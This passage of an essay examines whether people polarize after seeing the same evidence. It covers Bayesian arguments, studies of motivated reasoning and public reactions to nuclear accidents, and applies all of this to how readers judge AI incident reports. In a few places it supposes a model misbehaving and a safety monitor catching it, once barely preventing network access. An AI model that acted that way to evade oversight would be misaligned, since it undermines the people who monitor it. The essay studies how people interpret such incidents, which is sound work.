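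Guess and Coppock had written that no repeat of the 1979 study using a direct measure found polarization. Velez and Liu's last two experiments don't contradict them, because they didn't repeat that study. Participants read a one-sided personal attack containing very little evidence, rather than mixed evidence, so the result is closer to a backfire effect than to two camps splitting over the same studies. Taber and Lodge's work comes closer to contradicting Guess and Coppock, because many of their students expressed stronger views after reading impassioned arguments on both sides from real interest groups.

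A heated setting may not be enough to make people more extreme. Coppock randomly put some people in a contentious situation before showing them information about global warming, and their views still moved in the direction of the information. Being the target of the insult may be what matters, though two experiments with different methods aren't enough to establish that.

Reminding people of a conflict can push them apart even when they are given no evidence. Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026), in *Us vs Them*, surveyed 12,960 Americans about economic and cultural issues without giving them any news. Before giving their opinions, some participants chose the group that most threatened people like them, from a list that ran from tax-evading billionaires to trade union activists. The control group first answered questions about threatening animals, and chose its human enemies only after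 giving its opinions. Thinking about an enemy first raised disagreement between the groups by 8% to 35%, depending on the issue.

The result fits Kuhn and Lao's suspicion that engaging with an issue can polarize people without evidence. It also makes AI incidents harder to study, because people read the report of a serious incident and the arguments about it on the same day. If the camps then moved further apart, surveys taken before and after the incident could not show whether the facts or the arguments had divided them.

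### Does one political side update less?

Some psychologists hold that conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, others that both sides resist unwelcome evidence about equally, and others that people at both extremes are the rigid ones. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), researchers from all three schools designed a test together. They listed 44 ways to measure rigidity but unanimously agreed on only one, which was how far people shift their beliefs toward new evidence.

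In two studies, a total of 6,181 people rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read that university research supported the statements, then rated them again. The statements came in matched pairs. One person might judge whether the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, while another judged whether state economies do better under Republican governors.

Liberals and conservatives both moved in the direction of the evidence. In the first study, liberals moved 20.4 points on average and conservatives 17.7. In the second, they moved 14.7 and 12.8 points respectively. These gaps are tiny compared with the variation within each side, so knowing someone's politics barely helps predict how much they will update. People with more extreme political views moved only slightly less, by a little over one point for each standard deviation of extremity.

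Depending on the topic, 18% to 25% of participants in the first study and 11% to 17% in the second rated a statement as *less* accurate after seeing evidence for it. These drops may not be backfire, because there was no control group, and people who answer the same question twice on a 100-point scale often give a lower number the second time for no particular reason. The lack of a control group also makes it harder to interpret the ratings of the majority, who moved toward the evidence. Some of them may have raised their ratings because the experimenters had just told them that the statement was correct.

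### How far parallel updating reaches

Coppock makes the broadest case for parallel updating. Across the 20 survey experiments in his dissertation, he found no group, whether defined by demographics or prior views, that moved away from the information on average. The average effect was 0.21 standard deviations, which is small by social science convention. It might move someone from 2 to 2.5 on a seven-point scale. In most cases some of the effect remained at least ten days later, though it had usually shrunk.

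Most of these experiments lasted minutes, and longer exposure might have a different effect. Deliberative Polls offer one check, because they bring ordinary citizens together to read balanced material and discuss it at length. *Deliberative Distortions?* examined 21 of them and found that the discussion groups did not routinely polarize and perhaps moderated slightly. This is reassuring about long, moderated discussions with balanced briefings, but it is much weaker evidence about months of argument online, where people can also avoid whatever they don't want to read.

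Survey volunteers may also respond differently from other people. Guess and Coppock cite evidence that online workers respond much as national samples do, but there are exceptions. In a survey conducted in 2000 and 2001, hearing that most of the people executed are African American had no clear effect on Americans' support for the death penalty. When Coppock repeated the question with online workers in 2015, the same argument lowered their support noticeably. The different participants, the later date, or both could explain the change. Also, none of these people were professionals who had spent their careers publicly supporting one side of the question.

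The most serious limit in applying these studies to AI incidents may be the kind of evidence they used. Guess and Coppock's participants read that the death penalty reduces crime or that it doesn't, and Bowes and colleagues told theirs which statement the research supported. Participants in both studies knew which side the evidence was meant to support and only had to decide how much weight to give it. A report like the one about the stolen password isn't labeled as supporting either side, so two readers could each follow the evidence as they saw it and still end up further apart.

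## Can reasonable people move apart after the same evidence?

Reasonable people can move apart after seeing the same evidence if they disagree about something besides the claim in dispute, such as whether the source is honest. It is harder to tell whether people who do move apart have such reasons, because most experiments on biased reasoning can't distinguish someone who wants a claim to be true from someone who already had grounds to expect it.

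In symbols, for a claim H and a piece of evidence E, the odds form of Bayes' rule is:

*P(H|E) ÷ P(not-H|E) = (P(E|H) ÷ P(E|not-H)) × (P(H) ÷ P(not-H))*

The bar means "given", and the first term on the right is the likelihood ratio. This ratio doesn't depend on a reader's starting odds, so two readers who agree on it must move in the same direction, however much they disagree about H (unless one is already certain and doesn't move).

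The gap between two readers can grow in percentage points even when the same evidence shifts their odds by the same factor. For example, evidence that doubles the odds moves a reader at 50% to 67% and a reader at 10% to 18%, which widens the gap from 40 points to 49.

Jern and colleagues point out that two people who share a likelihood ratio can't move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. This rules out a believer and a sceptic moving toward each other as well as moving apart, although people often treat the first as a sign of good sense and the second as a sign of bias. Jern and colleagues use an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones to show how reasonable people can move apart. Two spectators, Alice and Bob, glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so Alice becomes more confident that Smith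 is the stronger player and Bob becomes more confident that Jones is. Neither has reasoned badly, although one of them is wrong about who is playing white.

### A report from a lab that may not be candid

Suppose a lab publishes a report of an alarming incident. H is the claim that such systems are very dangerous, and V is the claim that the report is candid. Two readers agree on how likely the lab would be to publish such a report in each of four situations. A candid lab would be more likely to publish one if its systems were dangerous (0.6) than if they weren't (0.2). A lab that is not candid would be less likely to publish one if its systems were dangerous (0.2) than if they weren't (0.4), because it might hide a real danger but exaggerate a harmless event to make its technology look powerful.

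The readers disagree only about how likely the situations are. Reader A gives H a probability of 0.7 and V a probability of 0.9. Reader B gives each 0.2. Both treat H and V as independent before the report arrives, so each reader multiplies two probabilities to get the starting probability of a situation. A's starting probability that the systems are dangerous and the report is candid is 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63.

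| Situation | Chance of the report | A: before | A: before × chance | B: before | B: before × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, candid | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.378 | 0.04 | 0.024 |
| Not dangerous, candid | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.054 | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| Dangerous, not candid | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.014 | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| Not dangerous, not candid | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.012 | 0.64 | 0.256 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.458 | 1.00 | 0.344 |

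Each reader's new estimate of the danger is the sum of the two "dangerous" entries divided by the total. A gets (0.378 + 0.014) ÷ 0.458, or about 0.86. B gets (0.024 + 0.032) ÷ 0.344, or about 0.16. A rose from 0.70 and B fell from 0.20, although they read the same report and agreed on every number in the second column.

B's credence falls because B thought from the start that the most likely case was a harmless system and a lab prone to exaggeration, and an alarming report is fairly likely in that case. The likelihood ratio is about 2.5 for A and about 0.8 for B. Their trust in the source also diverges, with A's confidence that the report is candid rising from 0.90 to 0.94 and B's falling from 0.20 to 0.16.

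If B had put V at 0.9, as A did, B would have risen to about 0.39. In this example, the direction of the change depends only on trust. Readers become more worried if they give the lab better than a one-in-three chance of being candid, and less worried if they give it a lower chance. A worried reader who distrusts the lab as much as B does would drop from 0.70 to about 0.64. The same report would bring that reader and a trusting sceptic closer together, from 50 points apart to about 26.

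The kind of distrust also matters. B suspects the lab of hype. If B instead suspected it of burying bad news, B would expect a lab with harmless systems that wasn't candid to almost never publish an alarming report (0.05 instead of 0.4). The report would then raise B's probability from 0.20 to 0.47.

The split also doesn't have to last. If the lab's candor stays the same and similar reports keep arriving, B's probability is still 0.16 after the second report, but it rises to 0.25 after the fourth and just over 0.5 after the seventh. Such reports are most common when the systems are dangerous and the lab is candid, so enough of them eventually outweigh B's initial doubt. Something else would have to explain a reader who never budged, however many reports came in.

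### When Bayes' rule permits a split

Jern and colleagues worked out the general condition for a split using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows showing what influences what. They assumed that both people accept the same diagram and the same conditional probabilities, and differ only in their starting beliefs. A split is then possible only if they disagree about something that can affect the evidence without going through H. The lab's candor meets that condition, but the speed of progress in computer chips might not. If chip progress affects the incident report only by making dangerous systems more or less likely, the two readers have to move in the same direction.

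To see how unusual such splits are, the researchers generated random probabilities for the three simplest networks that allow them, with 20,000 trials in each simulation. People diverged in about 5% to 12% of trials. Divergence therefore doesn't require carefully chosen numbers. But these rates don't estimate how often people reasonably diverge in life, because real disputes aren't random networks and the count included very small movements.

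They also offered two Bayesian readings of the 1979 capital punishment experiment. In the first, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder but thinks most experts disagree with her. Bob is 80% sure that it doesn't, and also thinks most experts disagree with him. Both believe that studies reach the correct result 90% of the time if the experts are right, but only half the time if the experts are wrong, because of the experts' bias. Two conflicting studies are therefore more likely if the experts are wrong, so Alice and Bob each take the conflict as evidence for their own view. Alice's belief in deterrence rises from 80% to about 88%, while Bob's falls from 20% to about 12%.

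The second reading doesn't assume that anyone distrusts experts. If Alice thinks the deterrent effect is probably very strong, and one study finds a very strong effect while another finds a very weak one, she has reason to treat the second study as a fluke. Bob, who thinks the effect is probably very weak, has the same kind of reason to dismiss the first.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the data can't rule out that the students reasoned in one of these ways. There is also less polarization to explain than they supposed, because later experiments found that most of it disappears when researchers measure views directly. They also discuss a 1975 experiment by Batson, which is closer to the case of an AI incident because it involved a single piece of evidence. Batson gave Christians and sceptics a story in which church leaders cover up proof that Jesus was not the son of God. The sceptics'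 faith weakened further and the believers' faith grew stronger. In Jern and colleagues' reading, if believers expect their faith to be attacked because it is true, an attack could reasonably strengthen it.

Many people will find that explanation too convenient, because one can make almost any reaction look reasonable by inventing the right background beliefs. The same worry applies to Reader B, whose conclusion depends on the 0.2 that B assigned to the lab's candor. Bayes' rule doesn't determine that number. It could come from a record of reports that the lab later had to correct, or from B's annoyance at people who worry about AI. In the second case, the conclusion is worth little even though the arithmetic is sound. Lord, Ross and Lepper defended suspicion of contrary studies on a similar condition, that the original belief be no stronger than the evidence for it warrants.

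In the example, A's view of the danger raises A's trust in the report while the report raises A's view of the danger. This looks like the circular reasoning for which Lord and colleagues criticized their students, but it is legitimate as long as the reader keeps every possibility in the calculation. A second way to go wrong, even with a well-founded prior, is to decide first whether to believe the report and then forget the doubt, which makes the reader overshoot. If B rounded the 20% chance of candor down to zero, B's estimate would fall to 0.11 instead of 0.16. Jern and colleagues suggest that the 1979 students may have made this mistake, rejecting the unwelcome study completely when they should only have discounted it.

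### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

Readers usually have to think of possible explanations for a result themselves, and the capital punishment experiments suggest that they try harder when they dislike the result. Kelly asks whether beliefs formed in this lopsided way can still be reasonable.

He imagines two versions of Cebes, a character in Plato's dialogues, listening to Socrates argue that people have immortal souls. The first Cebes rejects the argument because he already believes its conclusion is false. The second is equally sure it's false, so he examines the argument with unusual care and discovers that a key word changes meaning halfway through. Only the first is dogmatic. The second has found a real flaw, which would be just as good a reason to reject the argument if a believer in immortal souls had found it.

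Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbor. A supporter attributes the difference to deterrence and stops there, while an opponent keeps looking and finds another difference between the states that could explain it. Kelly argues that the comparison now really does support deterrence less strongly for the opponent than for the supporter, because how far evidence supports a hypothesis depends partly on which rival explanations a person knows about. Darwin's theory weakened the case for a divine designer in this way, even for people with no reason to prefer his theory, because they now had to divide their confidence between two explanations.

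For a single piece of evidence, extra scrutiny can only shrink the effect. Incident reports, however, usually contain both good and bad news, and extra scrutiny of one or the other can push people in opposite directions. Suppose that, at face value, a model's misbehavior would double the odds of serious danger and the monitor's success would halve them. A worried reader looks into the monitor, finds that it caught the model partly by luck, and multiplies the odds by 0.8 instead of 0.5, for a combined ratio of 1.6 (2 × 0.8). A sceptic looks into the misbehavior, finds a badly worded instruction, and multiplies by 1.25 instead of 2, for a combined ratio of about 0.6 (1.25 × 0.5). The worried reader moves from 70% to 79% and the sceptic from 20% to 14%, though what each found may be true.

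Kelly argues that these two readers no longer have the same evidence in the full sense, because each knows an explanation of the shared data that the other doesn't. He also doubts that it is wrong in itself to think harder about surprising results, since scientists spend far more effort on results their theories can't explain than on those they can.

He does disagree with Lord and colleagues about discounting studies that conflict with a well-founded belief. Suppose two people read the same ten studies in opposite orders, and each discounts whatever conflicts with the view formed from the first few. They could end up with opposite convictions only because of the reading order. This is a good objection to people who settle how far to trust a source and never reconsider. It doesn't apply to the worked example, because Bayes' rule lets later reports change the reader's trust in earlier ones,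 and the order doesn't affect the final figures.

Kelly acknowledges a limit to his defense. Someone who doesn't know about this tendency can reasonably follow the evidence as it appears, but anyone who does also knows which way the evidence probably leans, and should be less confident in the beliefs the tendency has favored. He compares it to hearing about a stranger, Leopold, from a single acquaintance who passes on only the unflattering stories. It's reasonable to think badly of Leopold until you learn how the acquaintance has been selecting the stories. Kelly doesn't work out how large the correction should be, which would be hard because nobody knows what they would have found by searching equally hard on the other side.

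### Can people reasonably see their own drift coming?

In the worked example, A can't predict which way A's view will move. A sees a 46% chance that the lab will publish an alarming report. A would rise to 0.86 after a report and fall to 0.57 after silence, which is mildly reassuring. Weighted by their probabilities, these average exactly 0.70, A's starting point. The same holds for B, who would fall to 0.16 after a report and rise to 0.22 after silence.

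In standard Bayesian reasoning, the possible outcomes of an observation cannot all strengthen the same belief. This provides a test of whether someone is interpreting evidence reasonably. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favors red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. No set of background beliefs can justify his reasoning. A reader makes the same mistake by taking every alarming report as proof of danger and every quiet month as proof of a cover-up, or by taking every report as hype and every silence as evidence of safety.

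Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that real disagreements often fail this test because we can often predict which way our own opinions will drift. Bayesian explanations like the one Jern and colleagues offer therefore can't account for these disagreements. One of his examples is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. Cohen had no opinion on whether there is a sound distinction between statements true by definition and statements that depend on the facts. Most Oxford students accepted the distinction and most Harvard students rejected it, so he could have predicted his future opinion from his choice of university, even though the choice gave him no evidence about the distinction.

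Dorst attributes opinions formed like this to ambiguous evidence rather than irrationality, meaning evidence that leaves even a rational person unsure how to respond. For example, you might try a series of word puzzles with missing letters, where half the puzzles have solutions. If you find a solution, you know there is one. If you don't, you can't tell whether there is none or you missed an obvious one, so your confidence that there is one should fall only a little. Your confidence therefore rises a lot some of the time and falls a little the rest of the time, which makes a small rise on average. Over many puzzles, you can predict that you will come to think more than half of them have solutions, even though each attempt makes you more accurate about that puzzle.

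Suppose half the puzzles have solutions and you find half of those, so you succeed a quarter of the time. If your confidence that a puzzle has a solution falls from 50% to 45% whenever you fail to find one, your average confidence rises to about 59%. Yet your average squared error, a common measure of inaccuracy, drops from 0.25 without looking to 0.18. It would drop further, to 0.17, if your confidence fell to 33% after each failure, and then your average confidence would stay at 50%. A critic can therefore say that you should have allowed for how often you miss solutions. Dorst replies that this assumes a rational person can always tell what the rational response is, and he thinks a person with ambiguous evidence can reasonably be unsure. It is less clear whether this reply works for someone who has failed at hundreds of puzzles and later seen the answers, since they have a good idea of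 how often they miss a solution.

In an essay for Phenomenal World, Dorst applied the idea to selective scrutiny. Suppose you doubt that cutting corporate tax helps the economy, and you have time to check only one of two conflicting studies. If you find a flaw, you know what to make of that study, but if you don't, you are left wondering what you overlooked. So it makes sense to check the study in which you expect to find a flaw, which is the one you disagree with. Dorst therefore defends the search itself, while Kelly mainly defends the beliefs that result from it. Kelly's correction still seems to apply, because a person who knows that they always inspect the other side's studies also knows that they haven't checked their own side's for flaws.

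### Telling a wish from a prior

None of this shows that people who polarize are reasoning well, but it does make bad reasoning much harder to detect. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticize the two most common experimental designs on these grounds. In one, researchers describe the same method as reaching a welcome or an unwelcome result, as in the 1979 experiment. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or a hostile political party. Both designs change how well the information fits what people already had reason to expect, as well as how well it fits what they would like to believe.

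In a 2013 experiment, Kahan told some Americans that people who accept climate change do better on a test of open-minded thinking, and told others that climate sceptics do better. People on the left rated the test as more valid in the first case, and people on the right rated it as more valid in the second. This looks like wishful thinking, but prior beliefs could also explain it. Someone who already thought climate sceptics were closed-minded would doubt a test that ranked them as more open-minded, whatever that person wished to be true.

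The same three researchers tried a design without this defect in *Bayesian or biased?* (2020). In the first of two studies, 501 Americans judged the probability that each of 16 political statements was true. After each judgment they saw the word "true" or "false", knowing that this signal was correct two times out of three. Everyone should therefore have used a likelihood ratio of 2, and the researchers could calculate the probability each person should have reached. They found little sign that people who are good at analytical thinking use that skill to protect their politics, as Kahan's results had suggested. The better analytical thinkers came closer to the calculated probability.

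The design also measures beliefs as well as opinions of the evidence, and the two can differ considerably. Tappin and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee were especially critical of research linking coffee to a disease in women, but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

Some experiments that separate wishes from priors do find that wishes affect how people weigh evidence. PsyPost reported on a study by Tappin that used the 2016 American presidential election, in which some Trump and Clinton supporters expected the other candidate to win. These people gave more weight to polls that showed the result they wanted, and mostly did not favor polls that confirmed what they expected. In a 2024 experiment by Thaler, people first gave an estimate that they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. A source that might not be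 honest then told them that the truth was higher or lower. Their estimates gave them no reason to find either message more believable, but they tended to trust the one they preferred.

These tests depend on artificial signals. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, wanted a test that would work with realistic information, so they used the principle that the order of information shouldn't affect people's conclusions. In their first study, Americans read reasons for and against real ballot proposals, and learned either before or after reading them which party's politicians supported the proposal. If loyalty distorts how people read reasons, an endorsement from their own party should have more influence when it comes first. Endorsements had more than twice the effect of a favorable reason, but their timing made no difference. Someone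 who honestly believes that their party backs better policies could respond this way.

The second study removed the parties and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those assigned to argue in favor were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those assigned to argue against it. The difference was nearly 12% among people who knew their side from the start. A randomly assigned side carries no information about a proposal's merits, so the extra difference is hard to explain as a sensible use of background knowledge. People may have paid more attention to information they could use, although the planned test of their memory for it was inconclusive.

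Little and Nunnari tentatively suggest that politicians and activists are more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend more time arguing. If so, motivated reasoning is a concern among the people who follow AI incidents most closely, since many of them know which side they will have to defend before they read a report.

### Limited attention and motivated reasoning compared

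People may also be trying to follow the evidence but can keep only a few explanations in mind. Jern and colleagues had designed an experiment in which Bayes' rule itself requires some people to polarize, and it turned out to be well suited to studying this limit.

They recruited 417 people online to diagnose an imaginary patient who had one of four diseases, two in each of two classes. A chart showed how common each disease was, and one class was more common overall. Participants said which class they thought the patient's disease belonged to, saw two contradictory test results, and answered again. In one condition, the first test indicated the most common disease in the likelier class, and the second indicated a rare disease in the other class. Because that disease was rare, the second result was probably wrong, and participants should have become surer of their first answer. People who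 start out thinking the other class is likelier should become surer of that class, so the two groups should polarize. In another condition, the chart made the result that contradicted participants' first answer the more believable of the two, so they should have become less sure. In a control condition, the tests indicated only the class, so participants had no reason to become more or less sure.

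When the researchers reminded participants that the two tests couldn't both be right and asked them to pick one, 43% became surer in the condition that called for more certainty, compared with 22% in the control condition. In the condition that called for less certainty, 63% became less sure, compared with 39%. So people responded to the structure of the problem, but far from perfectly. Without the reminder, the most common reaction among those who should have become surer was to become less sure.

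In 2025, Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated the experiment with 314 people and compared their answers with those of several computer models (*Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*). One model was an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Others could consider only 2, 10 or 100 candidate explanations at a time, giving more weight to those that fit the evidence and replacing those that didn't. Another set imitated motivated reasoning by favoring a preferred conclusion when searching for new explanations.

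An ideal reasoner who starts at 65% should rise to 83%, and one who starts at 35% should fall to 17%. Participants again tended to move in the right direction, and 45% became surer, compared with 31% in the control condition. But their average certainty rose no more than the control group's, so they polarized less than Bayes' rule required. The models limited to two explanations fit best. In this study, there was moderate evidence for the better of them over the ideal reasoner, at roughly nine to one.

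A second study, with 1,206 people, gave some participants a financial motive to prefer one explanation. They read about a problem in their home state, such as acid lakes, and learned that their taxes would rise by 5% if the problem had one of the two possible kinds of cause. They felt more personally affected, but the tax made no significant difference to how they revised their beliefs. The data favored a two-explanation model without motivated reasoning over every model that included it by more than 200 to 1.

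An imaginary tax is a weaker motive than a career or a public reputation, so the result doesn't show that motives are harmless in disputes over AI. Gelpí and colleagues also found that liberals and moderates started out more inclined to blame human activity for acid lakes and soil, whatever the chart showed. Politics may have affected people's starting views more than how they read the test results. An experiment that takes those starting views as given can't explain where Reader B's distrust of the lab came from.

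The study counts against the common assumption that mental limits always worsen polarization. Someone who can't keep in mind the possibility that the systems are harmless and the lab is exaggerating, alongside the more obvious explanations, may take an alarming report at face value and update in the same direction as everyone else. This could be one reason parallel updating is so common in experiments.

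### Judging a reader who has moved away

A sceptic who becomes less worried after an alarming report isn't necessarily reasoning badly. B's fall from 0.20 to 0.16 could come from a correct calculation, from having checked only the frightening parts of the report, or from not wanting regulation. A survey taken before and after would record the same two numbers in each case. A's rise to 0.86 could also come from either sound or biased reasoning, though worried readers are less likely to find it suspicious.

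What might reduce polarization depends on why readers polarize. In his *Phenomenal World* essay, Dorst compares two kinds of collective failure. People who eat badly would each do better by eating well, so teaching them about nutrition can work. People who overfish a common sea are each doing the best they can in their circumstances, so somebody has to change those circumstances. Similarly, lessons in reasoning may bring readers closer if they polarize because they reason poorly, but better reasoning won't bring them closer if they polarize because they have different grounds for trusting a lab.

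In the worked example, settling whether the report is candid, perhaps through an independent investigation, would stop the two readers from moving apart. If both learned for certain that it was candid, A would rise from 0.70 to 0.88 and B from 0.20 to 0.43. If they learned for certain that it wasn't, A would fall to 0.54 and B to 0.11. Either way, they would move in the same direction, though they would still disagree about the danger.

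## Do supporters and opponents of a technology draw opposite lessons from the same accident?

Supporters and opponents of a technology often explain the same accident in opposite ways, and in experiments they report that it shifted their views in opposite directions. Surveys taken before and after real accidents seldom show this split. More often, overall opinion turns against the technology for a few months or barely changes.

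Accidents are a harder test of parallel updating than the studies of gun control and capital punishment, because a breakdown that stops short of disaster isn't labeled as evidence for either side.

### A breakdown that ended safely

The experimental work closest to the case of an AI incident is Plous (1991), *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*. In its three studies, supporters and opponents of a technology read identical accounts of breakdowns that stopped short of catastrophe. Supporters focused on the safeguards that had worked, and opponents on the fact that the breakdown had happened. Supporters then reported that a future catastrophe seemed less likely than before, while opponents reported that it seemed more likely.

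The difference in what people noticed is the more secure finding, because it doesn't depend on measuring change. The reported shifts are open to the same objection as those in the 1979 experiment, since a supporter who says a breakdown was reassuring may only be restating support for the technology.

Even a real split wouldn't prove that either side had reasoned badly, since both had noticed something true. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is the chance of a breakdown multiplied by the chance that the safeguards then fail. A breakdown that the safeguards stopped should raise a reader's estimate of how often breakdowns happen and lower the estimate of how often safeguards fail. The net effect on the estimated chance of a catastrophe depends on how sure the reader already was of each estimate. In the invented figures below, each belief is a tally of past cases, and the reader adds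 the new case to it.

| Reader | Years with a breakdown | Safeguard failures per breakdown | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter who expects breakdowns but trusts the safeguards | 5 in 10 → 6 in 11 | 1 in 5 → 1 in 6 | 10% → 9% |
| Supporter who thinks breakdowns are rare | 1 in 10 → 2 in 11 | 1 in 10 → 1 in 11 | 1.0% → 1.7% |
| Opponent who expects safeguards to fail | 1 in 4 → 2 in 5 | 8 in 10 → 8 in 11 | 20% → 29% |
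| Opponent who expects breakdowns and is unsure of the safeguards | 5 in 10 → 6 in 11 | 1 in 2 → 1 in 3 | 25% → 18% |

The views of the supporter in the top row and the opponent in the third row move further apart, as Plous's participants said theirs did, and both people have reasoned correctly. But the supporter who thought breakdowns were rare should become more worried, and the opponent who doubted only the safeguards should become less worried. If that supporter instead claims to have been relying on the safeguards all along, they have changed their reason for confidence to fit the accident. We could catch this by asking people before an incident why they think a technology is safe or dangerous.

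### Near misses described in two ways

People with no side to defend tend to find near misses reassuring. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that organizations learn little from these events, in which chance helped avert a failure. Managers count them as successes and feel safer. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish this feeling from the calculated risk, so a manager could give the same odds as before and still act more boldly.

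Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, showed that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. The study covered decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took more risk, for example by going without precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and encouraged precautions. The pattern held for groups with different amounts of experience with the hazard. Experience may not protect people much in other fields either. Dolan (2019), in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, reported evidence that two common biases could distort how pilots judge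 past close calls.

These experiments measured what people chose to do, so they avoid the problem with self-reported change. They also suggest that whoever first describes an incident has some influence over what others learn from it. The same event could accurately be described as "the monitor caught the model" or "only the monitor stood between the model and the network".

Tinsley and colleagues did not compare supporters with opponents, however. Plous's participants supplied their own descriptions, and it is unclear whether a committed supporter would accept the alarming description from someone else. The two sides might also disagree about whether the event was a near miss. Feeling safer is a mistake if chance prevented the disaster, but some reassurance is reasonable if a safeguard worked as designed.

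### Three Mile Island

Americans disagreed about what to conclude from the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than forty polls from the following months and describes two interpretations. Optimists pointed out that the accident had hurt nobody and that the emergency systems had worked. Pessimists believed that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

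The Harris organization had been asking Americans for several years whether they favored building more nuclear plants. Before the accident, supporters led opponents by 26 percentage points. Shortly afterward they led by 1. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August. It dipped again when a presidential commission released its report on the accident in late October, and opponents led in two polls that autumn. By January 1980 supporters led by 12 points. Over the whole period, opponents gained 7 points.

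Opinions about safety moved less than opinions about building plants. In October 1978, 64% of Americans called nuclear plants very safe or somewhat safe. The week after the accident, 67% did, although the share who said "very safe" fell by five points. One reason may be that opinion had already turned negative. Harris had found majorities against a plant in their own community six months earlier, and that opposition barely changed after the accident.

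*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the accident as a sign that the public can change its mind quickly and press officials to act. The polls support the claim that opinion can change quickly, but they also show that it began to shift back within months.

Resources reports signs of polarization in answers to a question about sympathy for the antinuclear movement. Three months after the accident, the share of people who called themselves neutral was nine points lower than the year before. Sympathy for the movement had risen by four points and lack of sympathy by half a point. This is weak evidence that supporters and opponents moved further apart. The half-point rise could easily be due to chance, and as Kuhn and Lao pointed out, a neutral person taking a side is different from a committed supporter becoming more committed. Each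 poll also surveyed different people, so the totals can't show who changed their minds.

Question wording also affected the results. Across twelve questions that linked new plants to a statement about safety, opposition varied by 40 points depending on how much reassurance the question offered. Rewording a question could therefore change opposition more than the accident did in the Harris series.

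### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 was much harder to view optimistically. Eiser, Spears and Webley compared attitudes before and after it in a British community close to a nuclear power station. According to a later summary in *Reconciling nuclear risk* (Jones, Elgueta and Eiser, 2015), attitudes overall shifted slightly against nuclear power, and people who favored nuclear power were less likely to judge Chernobyl catastrophic.

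People's prior views affected how they judged the accident, but the community as a whole moved in the direction most outsiders would expect. This overall shift could have come mostly from opponents and the undecided, so it doesn't show that supporters and opponents moved equally. Nor does it support the idea that the accident strengthened one side as much as the other. Research on Britain as a whole found that opinion shifted only temporarily.

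In 1995 Eiser and other colleagues described how British supporters of nuclear power had kept their position. Some treated the accident as rare or as having little relevance to Britain. Others stressed the benefits of nuclear power, or argued that the accident would lead to stricter regulation and so make the industry safer in the long run. These arguments can be excuses, but they can also be correct. For example, the claim that a foreign accident has little relevance to British plants is a factual one that an engineer could check.

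Two small American studies suggest that an accident can make the same group more worried in one respect and less worried in another. McDaniels (1988), in *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, happened to survey 22 graduate students in Pittsburgh a few weeks before the accident. A month after it, he surveyed 19 others from the same program. On seven-point scales, the later group's average dread of nuclear power was 0.48 points higher, but its average rating of how likely a nuclear mishap was to be fatal was 0.68 points lower. By then, officials had documented relatively few deaths. The groups were too small for these differences to be conclusive.

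*Effects of the Chernobyl accident on public perceptions* reports on a survey of 69 residents of southwestern Washington State, who were questioned five months before the accident and one month after. After the accident, they thought and talked about their nearby nuclear plant more, but they were less inclined to expect that an accident there would give them cancer or cause genetic damage. Perhaps Chernobyl reassured them because they had imagined something worse than what the news showed.

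McDaniels suggests that averages may also have moved so little because Chernobyl reinforced the attitudes people already had. That would be polarization, or close to it, but his sample of 41 students was too small to test this.

Public reaction to the Fukushima accident in March 2011 varied widely by country. According to Jones and colleagues, support for nuclear power collapsed in Japan, and opposition rose and stayed higher in Germany and Switzerland. In Britain, France and Sweden the changes were smaller or didn't last. The facts of the accident alone can't explain these differences, because they were the same for every country. Existing policy, national politics and distance from the plant may all have contributed.

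Jones and colleagues also surveyed 140 staff and students at the University of Sheffield about a month after Fukushima. Respondents had to choose a mix of energy sources that met all of Britain's demand for electricity, so they couldn't simply reject everything they disliked. Supporters of nuclear power gave it 36.5% of the mix on average, and everyone else gave it about 10%. Both groups said the accident had made them rely less on nuclear power, though supporters reported only a slight effect.

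In Plous's studies the two sides reported moving in opposite directions, but here they reported moving in the same direction. A direct comparison casts doubt on that shift. The Sheffield group as a whole gave nuclear power about the same share as a national sample had the year before, between 21% and 24%. The two samples were different people recruited in different ways, and the researchers identified supporters only after the accident, so anyone Fukushima had turned against nuclear power would have counted as a non-supporter. Still, the mismatch between the reported shift and this comparison is another reason to be careful with people's own accounts of how far an event has moved them.

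### A chemical fire and a planned incinerator

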